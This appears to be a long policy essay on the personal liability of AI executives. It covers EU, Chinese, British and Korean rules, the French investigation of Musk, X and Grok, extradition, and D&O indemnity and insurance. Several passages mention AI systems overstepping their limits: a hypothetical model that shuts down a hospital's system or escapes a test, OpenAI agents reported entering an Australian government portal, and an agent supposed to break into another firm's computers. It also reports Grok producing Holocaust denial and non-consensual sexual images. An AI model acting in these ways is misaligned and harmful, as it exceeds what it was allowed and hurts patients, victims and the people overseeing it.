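Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has somebody else develop it, and puts it on the market under their own name. The provider could in principle be an individual, but at a frontier AI company it is the company.

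Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider if it shows that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules on general-purpose models, gave misleading answers to its questions, refused it access to a model for evaluation, or ignored its demand to fix a problem. Article 101 has no penalty for a manager who gives the Commission a false answer, whereas a manager who gives one to Ofcom can be imprisoned in Britain.

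Companies that provide the most capable models must also report serious incidents and assess and reduce "systemic" risks. These risks include large-scale harm to public health or safety. If the company in the hospital example launched its model in the EU without dealing with the failed test, the Commission would have a strong case for a fine. Its case over the test itself would be weaker, because the Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market.

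A fine of this size could still change the company's decision. In the earlier example, launching on time without the repair left the company $75m better off. With turnover of $20bn, it would face a maximum fine of $600m. It would then prefer to make the repair if it thought the chance of the Commission catching it and imposing the full fine was more than one in eight. The chief executive would still gain her $20m by launching on time, unless the board took it away.

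Managers covered by the AI Act remain subject to other laws. National criminal law still applies to an executive who commits fraud in France or Germany, and directors still owe whatever duties their own company law imposes.

### China's penalties for personal data

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, punishes companies and individuals for the same breach. Under the lower of Article 66's two levels of penalty, the authorities can fine a company up to 1m yuan (about $140,000) if it refuses to correct unlawful handling of personal data after a warning. They can also fine the person directly in charge, and others directly responsible, between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan each.

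In serious cases, the maximum fine for the company rises to 50m yuan or 5% of its previous year's turnover, and the authorities can suspend its business or revoke its licence. Each responsible individual faces a fine of 100,000 to 1m yuan. The authorities can also temporarily ban that person from serving as a director, supervisor, senior manager or personal information protection officer of the companies concerned.

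The article requires direct responsibility but doesn't specify whether the individual must have acted knowingly or carelessly, which leaves the authorities a lot of discretion. A chief executive who approved training a model on people's private messages would be an obvious candidate for a penalty. It is less clear whether "directly in charge" would include a chief executive who had delegated all decisions about training data.

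The maximum fine, about $140,000, is small for a rich founder. It is less than 1% of the $20m that the chief executive in the worked example gains from launching early. The ban is a more serious threat, because she could lose her job and whatever she expected to earn from it. Chinese law also avoids the choice Ofcom faces, because penalizing the company does not protect the person responsible.

Article 66 punishes the misuse of personal data, not dangerous AI as such. It would apply to a laboratory that trained a model on data it had no right to use, or failed to protect its users' conversations. It might apply to the hospital example if the patients were in China and the model copied their records, although the company could argue that it never decided to collect them. The law would be of little use if the model only shut down the hospital's system, however many patients the hospital had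 to turn away. It applies most easily to laboratories based in China, such as DeepSeek.

### The penalties compared

The table gives the maximum penalty for an individual. Where a rule punishes only the company, it gives the company's penalty instead.

| Rule | Who is liable | For what | Fault required | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: *Online Safety Act 2023*, section 110 | Senior manager whom the company named to Ofcom | The company ignores an information notice | Failure to take all reasonable steps | Fine |
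| Britain: section 110 | The same named manager | The company gives false information, destroys evidence or encrypts its answer to keep it from Ofcom | Failure to take all reasonable steps | Two years in prison |
| Britain: *Online Safety Act 2023*, sections 138 and 202 | Any officer | The company disobeys an Ofcom order on child safety or intimate images | Consent, connivance or neglect | Two years in prison |
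| Britain: *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, section 99 | Maker or supplier of the tool | Making or supplying a nudification tool | A reasonable person would see it as meant for that use; defence of all reasonable steps | Three years in prison |
| Britain: section 99 | Officers of a company that commits the offence | The company makes or supplies a nudification tool | Consent or connivance | Three years in prison |
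| Britain: *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, section 250 | Company only | Any offence by a senior manager acting within their authority | Whatever the manager's offence requires | Fine on the company |
| EU: AI Act, Article 101 | Provider of the model, normally a company | Breaking the rules on general-purpose models, or obstructing or misleading the Commission | Intention or negligence | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
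| China: Personal Information Protection Law, Article 66 | People directly in charge or directly responsible | Serious misuse of personal data | Direct responsibility; no state of mind specified | 1m yuan and a temporary ban from senior posts |

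## What happens when the executive lives in another country?

Most people who run the leading AI companies live in the United States. A foreign court can convict them, but it cannot send police there to arrest them. The French case against Elon Musk is the best current example of how far a foreign prosecutor can get. It concerns the social network X and Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI built and made available through X.

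### How the French case grew

The case began on 12 January 2025, when the Paris prosecutor's office received two reports about the alleged use of X's algorithm for foreign interference, one from a member of parliament and one from a senior official at a public institution (Paris prosecutor's office, 2025). The member of parliament, Eric Bothorel of President Macron's party, objected to unexplained changes in the algorithm and to Musk's personal interventions in running the platform, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*. In July, prosecutors asked the gendarmerie, a national police force, to investigate X and the individuals behind it for two computer offences. X denied everything and refused to meet the authorities' demands. It said they had asked for its recommendation algorithm and live data on all users' posts.

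Prosecutors widened the investigation to include Grok in November 2025, after it wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection. Grok later withdrew the claim, but denying the Holocaust is a crime in France. Prosecutors also added complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of minors to the investigation. A Reuters explainer in Deccan Herald (2026) describes part of their reasoning. In 2025, X replaced a child-protection tool called SAFER with its own system. Between June and October, the number of reports concerning France that X sent to the American centre for missing and exploited children fell by 81.4%. A drop that steep in four months looks more like a failure to detect abuse than a decline in abuse on the platform.

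In January 2026, after users had got Grok to make huge numbers of sexual images of real people, prosecutors added sexual deepfakes to the list. On 3 February, they searched X's Paris office, and the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) announced that it had summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. It summoned them as the "de facto and de jure managers" of X at the time of the events, as translated in CBS News' *X office in France searched as Paris prosecutor summons Elon Musk* (2026). This most naturally means that Yaccarino held the formal post and Musk ran the company in practice, much like the founder in the hospital example.

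The dates support the case against Musk more than the case against Yaccarino. She was chief executive from May 2023 to July 2025, so she had left before Grok's posts about Auschwitz and the wave of deepfakes. But the complaints about the algorithm fall within her tenure.

Neither Musk nor Yaccarino came to Paris on 20 April. They had no obligation to attend, as Bernama's *France opens judicial probe into Musk and X after interview no-show* (2026) notes, and prosecutors said the investigation could continue without them. On 7 May, the prosecutors announced a judicial investigation, which puts independent investigating judges in charge. They asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies (X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings) under formal investigation. In September, Boursorama's *Face à l'explosion de la criminalité en ligne, une "cybercombattante* (2026), an AFP report, still described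 this only as a request by the prosecutors.

### The suspected offences

The offences in the table come from the May announcement by the Paris prosecutor's office (2026). No court has found that Musk, Yaccarino or the companies committed any of them. The right-hand column roughly compares them with American law, which would matter if France asked the United States to extradite Musk.

| Suspected offence in France | Closest American crime |
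|---|---|
| Complicity in possessing sexual images of minors and distributing them as an organised group | Federal child pornography offences, if the person knowingly helped |
| Distributing AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent | Knowingly publishing such images, a federal crime since 2025 |
| Denying crimes against humanity, with the help of Grok | None; the First Amendment protects this speech |
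| Fraudulently extracting data from a computer system, as an organised group | Hacking, if nobody had authorised the access |
| Falsifying how a computer system works, as an organised group | Probably none, if X only changed its own algorithm |
| Violating the secrecy of electronic correspondence | Illegal interception, depending on the facts |
| Collecting personal data by fraudulent, unfair or unlawful means | No general federal crime |
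| Processing personal data without adequate security | No general federal crime |
| Running a platform to enable illegal transactions, as an organised group | Depends on the transactions |

Musk called the search a "political attack", and Boursorama's *Dérives possibles de X* (2026) reports that he described the Paris prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, as a puppet of left-wing NGOs. The justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, replied that French justice is independent and impartial. This is truer of the investigating judges than of the prosecutors, who are subordinate to the minister, although he may not instruct them in individual cases.

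Musk has some support for his view that the case is politically motivated. Bothorel belongs to the president's party, and treating a company's changes to its own algorithm as a computer crime is an unusual legal theory. Daily Sabah's *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, accused Musk of running online harassment campaigns against European leaders, which a defence lawyer could cite. But the case could be sound even if it is politically convenient, because the claim of political motive has little bearing on the images of children or the deepfakes, which authorities elsewhere have also investigated.

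### What French judges can do without him

In France, a suspect can be placed under formal investigation when there is serious or consistent evidence against them. This is neither a conviction nor a decision to hold a trial. A judge would normally summon Musk and hear him first. If he stayed away, the judge could issue a warrant that would also place him under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Such an investigation can take months or years, after which the judge either sends the case to trial or drops it.

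Staying away disadvantages the suspect too. A suspect who appears and comes under formal investigation can see the case file through a lawyer and ask the judge to pursue evidence in their favour. At a voluntary interview, Musk could also have remained silent or left, though anything he said would have gone on the official record.

If the case reaches trial, a French court can convict Musk in his absence. A defendant who never received proper notice can later object to the judgment and get a new trial, but one who knew about the trial and chose not to attend can normally only appeal. The court could impose a fine or a prison sentence, but American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' criminal penalties. France would have to collect the fine from assets in France or in a country willing to help, and Musk would not serve the prison sentence until France had him in custody.

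The judges could also issue an arrest warrant before any trial, which would restrict Musk's travel beyond France. EU countries enforce one another's arrest warrants through a fast procedure run by judges. For certain serious crimes, including computer crime and offences involving sexual images of children, they do so without checking whether the act is also a crime in their own country. Musk would risk arrest if he visited Tesla's factory near Berlin. Outside the EU, France could ask Interpol to circulate a notice, but each country would decide whether to arrest him.

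This threat is real. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, when he landed near Paris in 2024. Schechner (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *Elon Musk summoned to France to face criminal charges* that the same French prosecutors issued arrest warrants in early 2026 for executives of an Australian video site. As of May, they had not sought to arrest Musk. They may have wanted to leave room for him to cooperate, since they have said throughout that their aim is to make X comply with French law.

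How much an arrest warrant matters depends on how much the executive needs to travel. A founder who regularly visits factories, customers and conferences in Europe would have to give up those trips every year or risk arrest. A chief security officer who never needs to leave California may hardly notice the warrant, unless she later wants a job that requires travel.

### Evidence and mutual legal assistance

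French investigators can collect a good deal of evidence on their own. They searched X's Paris office and summoned X employees as witnesses for the week of 20 April. Grok's posts and many of the images were public. Prosecutors also say experts have told them that safeguards could have prevented the images, which might help prove the company was at fault.

It is harder to prove what Musk himself knew and decided. Under French law, an accomplice must have knowingly helped with the offence. The evidence would be internal messages, meeting minutes and testimony from people who worked with him, most of it presumably in the United States. The hospital example has the same difficulty. The attack would leave traces on the hospital's computers, but the security chief's memo and the chief executive's reply would be on a server in San Francisco.

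When an executive lives abroad, countries use mutual legal assistance, in which one country's authorities gather evidence at another's request, for example by questioning a witness, obtaining bank records or searching an office. France and the United States have had a treaty on this since the 1990s. A country can often help even if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, though it will usually be stricter about searches. It can refuse if the case is political or if helping would harm its essential interests.

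The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that the US Justice Department had written to the French authorities to say it would not help in Musk's case. In the letter, the department accused France of using criminal justice to interfere with an American business, and called its requests an attempt to draw the United States into a "politically charged criminal proceeding". *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over allegations of child abuse images*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, quotes the department's complaint that France was "wrongfully regulating through prosecution" the business of a social media platform.

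The complaint about regulating through prosecution has some merit. In their February statement, the prosecutors called the investigation "constructive" and said its goal was X's compliance with French law, which sounds more like a regulator than a criminal prosecutor. But prosecutors in most countries use the threat of charges to change companies' conduct. American prosecutors, for example, do this through deferred prosecution agreements with foreign companies.

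A month before the refusal, French prosecutors had sent information to the Americans. Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk*, reports that Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, made two referrals on 17 March, one of them to the Securities and Exchange Commission, America's stock market regulator. The prosecutors suggested that somebody might have deliberately stirred up the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing planned for June. The theory was bold, because a scandal about sexual images seems at least as likely to frighten investors as to attract them. If true, it would be a crime against American investors, so American officials had their own reason to investigate.

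The American refusal probably weakens the case against Musk more than the case against X. A court may be able to judge the company largely by what its products did in France. The case against Musk himself depends on evidence that only American authorities can compel, though a former colleague could go to Paris and testify voluntarily. Prosecutors elsewhere may also hold some of this evidence, and the Paris office has said it is sharing information with them.

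### Extradition

Extradition is when one country hands a person over to another for trial or punishment. To get Musk from the United States, France would have to send a formal request based on an arrest warrant. An American judge would check that the treaty between the two countries covers the offence and that there is enough evidence to justify a trial. The Secretary of State would then decide whether to surrender him. There is no public sign that France has made such a request.

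The treaty requires double criminality: the conduct must be punishable by at least a year in prison in both countries. The two offences need not have the same name or elements. Helping to distribute sexual images of minors would qualify if the French evidence showed that Musk knew what he was helping with, but denying the Holocaust would not. A country can normally try an extradited person only for the offences on which the sending country agreed to surrender them, so if Musk were extradited over the images, France could not also try him for Grok's statements about Auschwitz.

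Even a request that met this test could fail. Musk is an American citizen, and the treaty does not oblige either country to surrender its own citizens, although the American government may choose to do so. The treaty also has exceptions for political offences and politically motivated requests. The American administration has already called the case politically charged, so it would be unlikely to send him.

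Suppose the hospital in the earlier example is in Lyon and has to turn people away, and a patient dies as a result. A French prosecutor might charge the chief executive with involuntary manslaughter. American states have similar offences, so double criminality would be easier to satisfy than for most of the suspected offences in Musk's case. The harder part would be showing an American judge that she was reckless, or at least grossly negligent, because ordinary carelessness is usually not enough for manslaughter in the United States. Hacking would be a weaker basis for extradition, because nobody at the company meant to break into the hospital's system.

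Countries that write new offences for technology executives should consider whether those offences would allow extradition. Britain's offence of ignoring an Ofcom information notice carries only a fine, so nobody could be extradited for it. Disobeying Ofcom's orders can lead to prison, but the United States has no equivalent regulator, so it may lack the matching offence that extradition usually requires. Henrietta Ronson, the lawyer who pointed out that many of the relevant executives live abroad, told New Law Journal that Britain's rule on intimate images "may be more symbolic than substantive". That is probably too pessimistic about executives who often travel to London, but fair for those who don't.

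An offence is much more likely to be enforceable against an executive abroad if it is based on something both countries already punish, such as lying to the authorities or causing a death. Lawmakers can also avoid the problem by acting against people and property within their own territory. A ban on managing a local subsidiary, for example, doesn't require another country's cooperation.

### How a home state can protect its executives

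The simplest way for a government to protect an executive is to refuse to help with evidence or extradition, because this requires no action. It can also act against foreigners who try to regulate its companies.

The United States imposed visa restrictions on five people it called "agents of the global censorship-industrial complex", according to Schechner. He treats the restrictions as part of a wider quarrel with Europe over online speech and does not link them to the French prosecutors.

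A visa restriction penalizes an official personally for doing her job, much as Europe and Britain threaten to penalize executives personally. It may work for the same reason, since an official with little to gain from a case may drop it to protect her career or family. Brousse wrote in a book published in September that she had "far more to lose than to gain" from such cases, and she told AFP that the pressure had several times made her head spin, but she carried on. One determined prosecutor is weak evidence of how other officials would respond, especially in a smaller country that depends more on American goodwill.

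An executive protected from a foreign prosecutor is still subject to the law at home. On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the companies behind Grok over sexual images of people who had not consented, some of them minors. Libnanews' *Grok* (2026) reports that the states accuse the companies of presenting the tool as safe. Virginia cites an estimate that Grok generated about three million sexualised images in eleven days. Musk does not risk prison in these cases because they are civil claims against companies, but the states can obtain documents and testimony in America that France cannot. If the evidence becomes public, French judges may be able to use it without asking the US government for help.

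The federal government could also reverse its refusal to cooperate. An arrest warrant or a conviction in absentia can last for many years and remain in force after the administration that refused has left office. An executive who relies on a friendly government could therefore lose its protection after the next election.

### OpenAI's appearance in Australia

In October 2026, Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney after the company's agents got into an Australian government portal. He apologised, whereas Musk stayed away and insulted the prosecutor.

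Kwon took a much smaller risk by attending the hearing in Sydney than Musk would have taken by attending the interview in Paris, so their choices don't necessarily show that OpenAI's leaders respect foreign law more than Musk does. A lawyer might well advise the same client to attend the hearing and avoid the interview. A parliamentary inquiry can embarrass a witness and recommend new laws, but it cannot convict him of hacking or keep him in the country while it investigates. Parliamentary privilege also generally prevents Australian courts from using a witness's evidence against him, whereas French prosecutors could have used anything Musk said.

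The accusations also differed. OpenAI could call the access to the portal a mistake in its testing, apologise and promise better controls. Musk would have had to answer claims that he was complicit in distributing images of child abuse, and an apology could have sounded like an admission of guilt.

A country that mainly wants to find out what happened may therefore learn more from a hearing than from a criminal summons. The Australian inquiry got a senior executive to answer questions in person within months of the incident. The French investigation had not got Musk to do the same after more than a year. But a hearing depends on the company's goodwill if the witness lives abroad, and it cannot punish anyone. If Australian police had wanted to interview Kwon as a suspect, he would have had good reason to stay in California.

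## How do executives behave once they are personally liable?

Nobody appears to have measured how AI executives behave once they are personally liable. The best evidence comes from nineteenth-century bankers, modern banks, South Korean workplaces and companies incorporated in Nevada. It suggests that executives take somewhat more care when they are personally at risk, but they also produce more paperwork, some avoid the job, and most want somebody else to pay if things go wrong.

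### More care

In nineteenth-century New England, a man's creditors could often take the property his wife had brought into the marriage. New laws then protected wives' property, but only in later marriages. Two otherwise similar bankers could therefore lose very different amounts if their banks failed, depending on when they had married.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) used this difference to study New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after a new law borrowed more, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. An early draft of the paper (Koudijs and Salisbury, 2016) found no sign that the extra risk led to more investment in the surrounding county.

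Bankers who married later may have been younger or less experienced, but that would not easily explain why the effect was largest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most. The bigger problem is applying the result to AI. These bankers stood to lose property if the bank did badly for any reason, whereas most modern rules penalise an executive for a particular failure. The losses also fell on the bank and its depositors. A banker who feared losing his house had good reason to protect the bank, but he might have cared much less about a risk to strangers.

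A more recent test comes from Nevada, which sharply reduced the personal liability of directors and officers in 2001. In *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs*, Donelson and Yust (2014) compared how companies incorporated in Nevada and elsewhere changed after the reform. The Nevada companies became less valuable and performed worse, and their chief executives' pay depended less on results. They also had to correct errors in their published accounts more often. The corrections are the most useful finding here because they suggest that managers became less careful when they faced less liability.

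*Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value* (Eldar, 2017) disputes this, arguing that the study used limited data and misunderstood the law. It also cites evidence that the stock market values Nevada companies more highly, relative to their assets, than companies incorporated elsewhere. JD Supra's *Officer exculpation is old news* notes that Nevada had let companies limit their officers' liability through their articles of incorporation since 1987. The 2001 reform changed much less for companies that had already done so. Some companies may also have chosen to incorporate in Nevada because their managers wanted little scrutiny.

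Bennett, Stulz and Wang (2026), in *What are the costs of weakening shareholder primacy?*, estimate that a later Nevada law had a similar effect, cutting the value of affected companies by more than 4%. But that law mainly weakened directors' obligation to put shareholders first, so its effect is poor evidence about personal liability. A fall in company value is also an imperfect measure of carelessness, because shareholders in an AI company might welcome a launch that puts hospitals at risk.

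Since 2016, Britain's Senior Managers Regime has held named people in banks responsible for particular parts of the business. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), one of the two regulators that run it, surveyed a sample of 140 firms and their senior managers. Its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports that 94% of the managers and 96% of the firms that replied thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covered less than 10% of the 1,500 institutions concerned. A sample of that size can be good enough if it is representative. The bigger problem is that the bankers were answering their own regulator, and the PRA itself advises caution about the results.

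The PRA also cites a survey by an independent body, the Banking Standards Board. In 2016, 58% of bank staff agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. By 2019, 66% agreed. This evidence is more convincing because staff were judging their bosses rather than themselves. But the survey had no comparison group, and attitudes may have improved anyway as the financial crisis receded.

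Australia copied the British idea for its banks. Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organisations. They concluded that the executives felt more accountable and worked more diligently as a result. They also interviewed people who reported to those executives, which partly guards against executives flattering themselves. None of these studies of British and Australian banks measured whether customers lost less money.

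South Korea has better data on harm. Its *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021) punishes "responsible managing officers" as well as companies when a failure to take safety measures leads to a serious accident. If a worker dies, the officer faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1bn won (about $700,000), although judges can suspend the prison sentence. The law took effect in January 2022 for businesses with at least 50 employees and for construction projects worth more than 5bn won. Smaller businesses and projects got extra time to comply, which gave researchers a comparison group.

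Park, Woo and Lee compared accident statistics for the two groups from 2017 to 2023 and found no statistically significant fall in injuries or deaths that they could attribute to the law. Occupational disease rates in construction did fall significantly, but many such diseases take years to develop, so a fall within two years could reflect changes in reporting.

The raw figures look better for the law. Deaths in industrial accidents fell from 644 in 2022 to 598 in 2023, but the government was reluctant to credit the law, according to Daum's *Fewer workers die at industrial sites*. Deaths in construction fell from 341 in 2022 to 276 in 2024, as BizHankook reports, but the industry was in recession, so there were fewer building sites where accidents could happen.

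Two years is too short to conclude that the law has failed. Small businesses may also have improved their safety early because they knew the law would soon apply to them, which would hide part of its effect. But the result is a reason to doubt that the threat of prison will make AI models safe quickly, because Korean executives knew far more about preventing falls from scaffolding than anybody knows about keeping an AI agent within its limits.

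### More paperwork

The effect on records is much clearer. For *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, Hickman and Brener (2024) interviewed senior people in the industry eight years after the British regime began. Some said that managers now documented their decisions more clearly and made them more conscientiously. Others described a "cover your back" mentality, in which managers called in lawyers or avoided risks to protect themselves. In *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (Hickman and Brener, 2025), all the participants appear to have agreed that documentation and accountability had improved, but they were divided about culture. They also thought firms had worked hardest on the regime when it was new, and regulators had since turned their attention elsewhere.

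Having to record the reasons for a decision can improve it. If the chief executive in the hospital example had to write down why she was launching despite the failed test, she might find that she had no good reason. But she could also commission a long report that nobody reads until a prosecutor asks for it. A document's date helps show whether it could have influenced the decision. An analysis that existed before she promised the launch date could have changed her mind, but one her lawyers assembled the night before the launch probably could not.

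Korean companies have produced a lot of paperwork meant to protect their chief executives. Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss*, written soon after the law took effect, describes safety staff preparing such documents and quotes a complaint that everyone was looking for ways to avoid responsibility. These are anecdotes from the law's first weeks, when companies were most nervous. They do fit the accident statistics, though, since safety managers who spend their time on these documents have less time for inspections.

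Some of the money may come from other parts of the business. Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Restricts Corporate ESG Investment* reports on research at Keimyung University that links the law to lower long-term investment in environmental, social and governance programmes. Worker safety arguably belongs in that category, so the law may just have moved money from voluntary programmes to compulsory ones. In Britain, the cost of the bankers' regime has become a political issue. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) set out plans to reduce the burden on firms while keeping high standards.

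Executives who become more careful about paperwork often become more careful about risk too. UK Finance, a trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 banks and found that banks had become more careful about taking risks, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. That was one aim of the rules after the financial crisis. In AI, the value of such caution would depend on which risks executives avoid. Delaying a model that has escaped from a test is sensible, but refusing to run the test for fear of an embarrassing result would be dangerous.

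### Less candour in writing

Two American cases have frightened chief security officers, who are often the first to learn that something has gone wrong. The cases give them conflicting incentives about disclosing problems and putting them in writing, because Joe Sullivan got into trouble for hiding a problem and Tim Brown got into trouble partly because his colleagues had written about one.

Sullivan was Uber's security chief in 2016, when hackers copied data on 57 million passengers and drivers. The FTC was already investigating an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to the agency days before the hackers contacted Uber. His team paid them $100,000 through a programme meant for honest researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Sullivan did not tell the FTC about the new breach. In October 2022 a jury convicted him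 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a crime. Prosecutors wanted 15 months in prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. The judge also asked why prosecutors had not charged Uber's former chief executive, Travis Kalanick. An appeals court upheld Sullivan's conviction in March 2025.

Sullivan's crime was covering up a hack, though many security chiefs saw his conviction as punishment for being hacked. The same law could apply to an AI company. If one of its AI agents broke into another firm's computers while the FTC was asking about such incidents, an executive who disguised the break-in as an authorised test would take much the same risk as Sullivan did.

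Brown ran security at SolarWinds when hackers used its software to get into American government agencies in 2020. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him and the company for fraud, alleging that they had knowingly overstated the company's security to investors. The SEC relied heavily on internal presentations and messages in which staff had been frank about weaknesses. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. Brown paid no penalty but spent two years as a defendant.

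A cautious executive could respond to Brown's case by making her public statements more accurate, or by telling her staff to discuss problems only by telephone. The second response is easier but much more dangerous, because engineers need an honest written account of a failed test to repair the model. No study seems to have measured how common this response is, and it would be hard to measure because people who avoid leaving records rarely document doing so.

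Banking offers some indirect evidence. British banks must give each other references about the past conduct of senior staff, so that someone with a bad record cannot simply move to another bank. Hickman and Brener's interviewees said that fear of being sued leads some firms to write vague references. Banks must also notify regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received only 16 such notifications about senior managers, or roughly one for every 490 senior posts. Senior bankers may have behaved very well, but some banks may have preferred letting people leave quietly to giving formal warnings that they would have had to report.

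### Refusing the post, or making it look smaller

When Britain's accountability rules took effect in March 2016, Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* reported that some bankers were turning down senior posts and others were playing down their importance. Its sources were lawyers and compliance experts, who had services to sell to nervous bankers.

The PRA found that bankers became less nervous about the regime once they were familiar with it. Hickman and Brener were surprised to hear that it had had little effect on recruitment, although some interviewees thought it could deter candidates for part-time board seats. They found no support for stories that candidates demanded "danger money". However, their interviewees knew the regime from the inside, so the study was less likely to include people who had refused to work under it.

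Weak enforcement may also explain why the bankers relaxed. In the regime's first four and a half years, the Financial Conduct Authority, the other regulator, opened 34 investigations and imposed one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*. The regime covered almost 50,000 firms by the end of that period. Bankers who read those figures have little reason to demand extra pay for the personal risk, and perhaps little reason to change their behaviour. Hickman (2023) concluded in *Reforming Bank Culture* that the regime was suitable in principle but falling short in practice.

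In 2024, 66% of 1,600 security chiefs surveyed by Proofpoint, which sells security software, were still concerned about personal liability. 72% said they would not join an employer that did not offer D&O insurance or something similar, though fewer would probably turn down a well-paid job in practice. But if a frontier AI company lost even a few experienced security chiefs, it might replace them with people who were less competent or less inclined to object.

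Executives can also respond more subtly, by keeping their power and passing the responsibility to others. Kim (2024), in a Korean construction journal, explains that under Korea's older safety law, companies usually delegated safety to site managers, factory managers or a safety executive. The chief executive often escaped punishment because the law penalised whoever had personally committed the violation. Korea passed the 2021 law in response.

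An AI company could do something similar by giving the final signature on a launch to a vice-president whom everyone expects to sign. It could also leave the decision to a subsidiary in a country with milder laws. No good estimate exists of how often companies do either, but Kim's account suggests that they will if liability depends only on who signed.

### Who pays the executive's bill

An executive who stays in a risky post will usually want protection from its costs, either through an indemnity from the company or through directors and officers (D&O) insurance. If the company or insurer pays her fine in full, the fine has very little effect on her beyond the damage to her reputation.

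Section 145 of Delaware's corporation law lets the company pay the executive's legal costs, damages, settlements and even fines when an outsider, such as the hospital or a regulator, brings a case. She must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was acting in the company's interests, or at least not against them. In a criminal case, she must also have had no reasonable cause to think her conduct was illegal. Unless a court decides, directors who are not involved in the case, independent lawyers or the shareholders judge whether she met these conditions.

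A company can pay an executive's lawyers during a case against her, provided she promises to repay the money if she is found not to be entitled to it. Most large companies commit to this in advance. If she wins, the company must reimburse her costs.

Derivative suits are different because a company that reimbursed its chief executive would be giving back the damages it had won from her. Delaware therefore lets the company cover her legal costs in such a suit but not a judgment or settlement. The company can still buy insurance that covers judgments and settlements, which is how insurers could pay part of the $190m Facebook settlement. In 2021 Delaware's Supreme Court held that the state's public policy does not forbid insurance even against fraud.

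The policies themselves cover less. A typical one does not pay for deliberate fraud or illegal profit once a court makes a final finding against the executive, so she has a strong reason to settle before then. Many policies also exclude fines, and most exclude claims for bodily injury. If a patient sued the chief executive in the hospital example, the executive would probably have to rely on the company's general liability insurance, which usually covers executives for what they do in their jobs.

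British law protects directors less. Under sections 232 to 234 of the Companies Act 2006, a company can indemnify a director against an outsider's claim for damages, but not against a criminal fine, a regulator's penalty, or damages she owes to the company itself. It can pay for her defence, but she must bear the cost if she is convicted or if the company sues her and wins. The Act also lets the company buy insurance for her, but English courts are reluctant to let anyone insure against the consequences of a deliberate crime, and it is unclear how they would treat a penalty for carelessness. These limits on indemnities apply only to directors, so an officer who is not on the board can negotiate a wider one.

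In Australia, section 199A of the Corporations Act stops a company from paying certain penalties for its officers, including those a court imposes for breach of the duty of care. If the regulator proves its case in court, the company also cannot pay the officer's legal costs of the proceedings. Section 199B does let the company insure officers against liability for carelessness, but not for a deliberate breach of duty to the company or misuse of their position. The company can insure legal costs in either case. Several Australian states ban any insurance against workplace safety fines.

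### AI exclusions

Insurers have begun to limit what they will cover. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for D&O and some other policies, which would rule out claims arising from almost any use, development or deployment of AI. A bank with a faulty chatbot would lose cover for one risk among many, but the policy would be nearly worthless to a company whose whole business is AI.

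Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from the data company Verisk. This could affect executives too, because the general liability policy would normally cover the injured patient's claim.

These exclusions may have changed less than they seem to. A particular company may not have accepted the wording, and a large customer can negotiate or pay more to avoid it. Since 2022, Delaware has also let companies insure their executives through their own insurance subsidiaries, so a rich AI company could replace some of the lost cover itself. A smaller laboratory would find this harder, so its executives might be more exposed than those at the companies with the most dangerous models.

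### A $10m fine in three legal systems

Suppose a court orders a chief executive, who also sits on her company's board, to pay a $10m civil penalty for launching a model without a required test. She has also spent $2m on lawyers. If the company is Australian, the penalty is for breach of the duty of care. The table shows how much of the $12m she would have to pay herself if the company were incorporated in Delaware, England or Australia, assuming she fights the case to the end and loses.

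| Place of incorporation | She honestly thought the test was unnecessary | She knew that the launch was illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Nothing, if the company agrees to indemnify her | $12m |
| England | $10m, unless an insurer can lawfully pay | $10m, or $12m if the company refuses to pay her lawyers |
| Australia | $12m without insurance; possibly nothing with it | $12m |

An executive who acted honestly might pay nothing in Delaware, because the company can pay both her penalty and her legal fees. In England the company can pay only the legal fees. In Australia it can pay neither, but it can buy insurance in advance that covers both, if the insurer is willing to cover penalties. A policy exclusion for AI would therefore hurt her most in Australia and least in Delaware.

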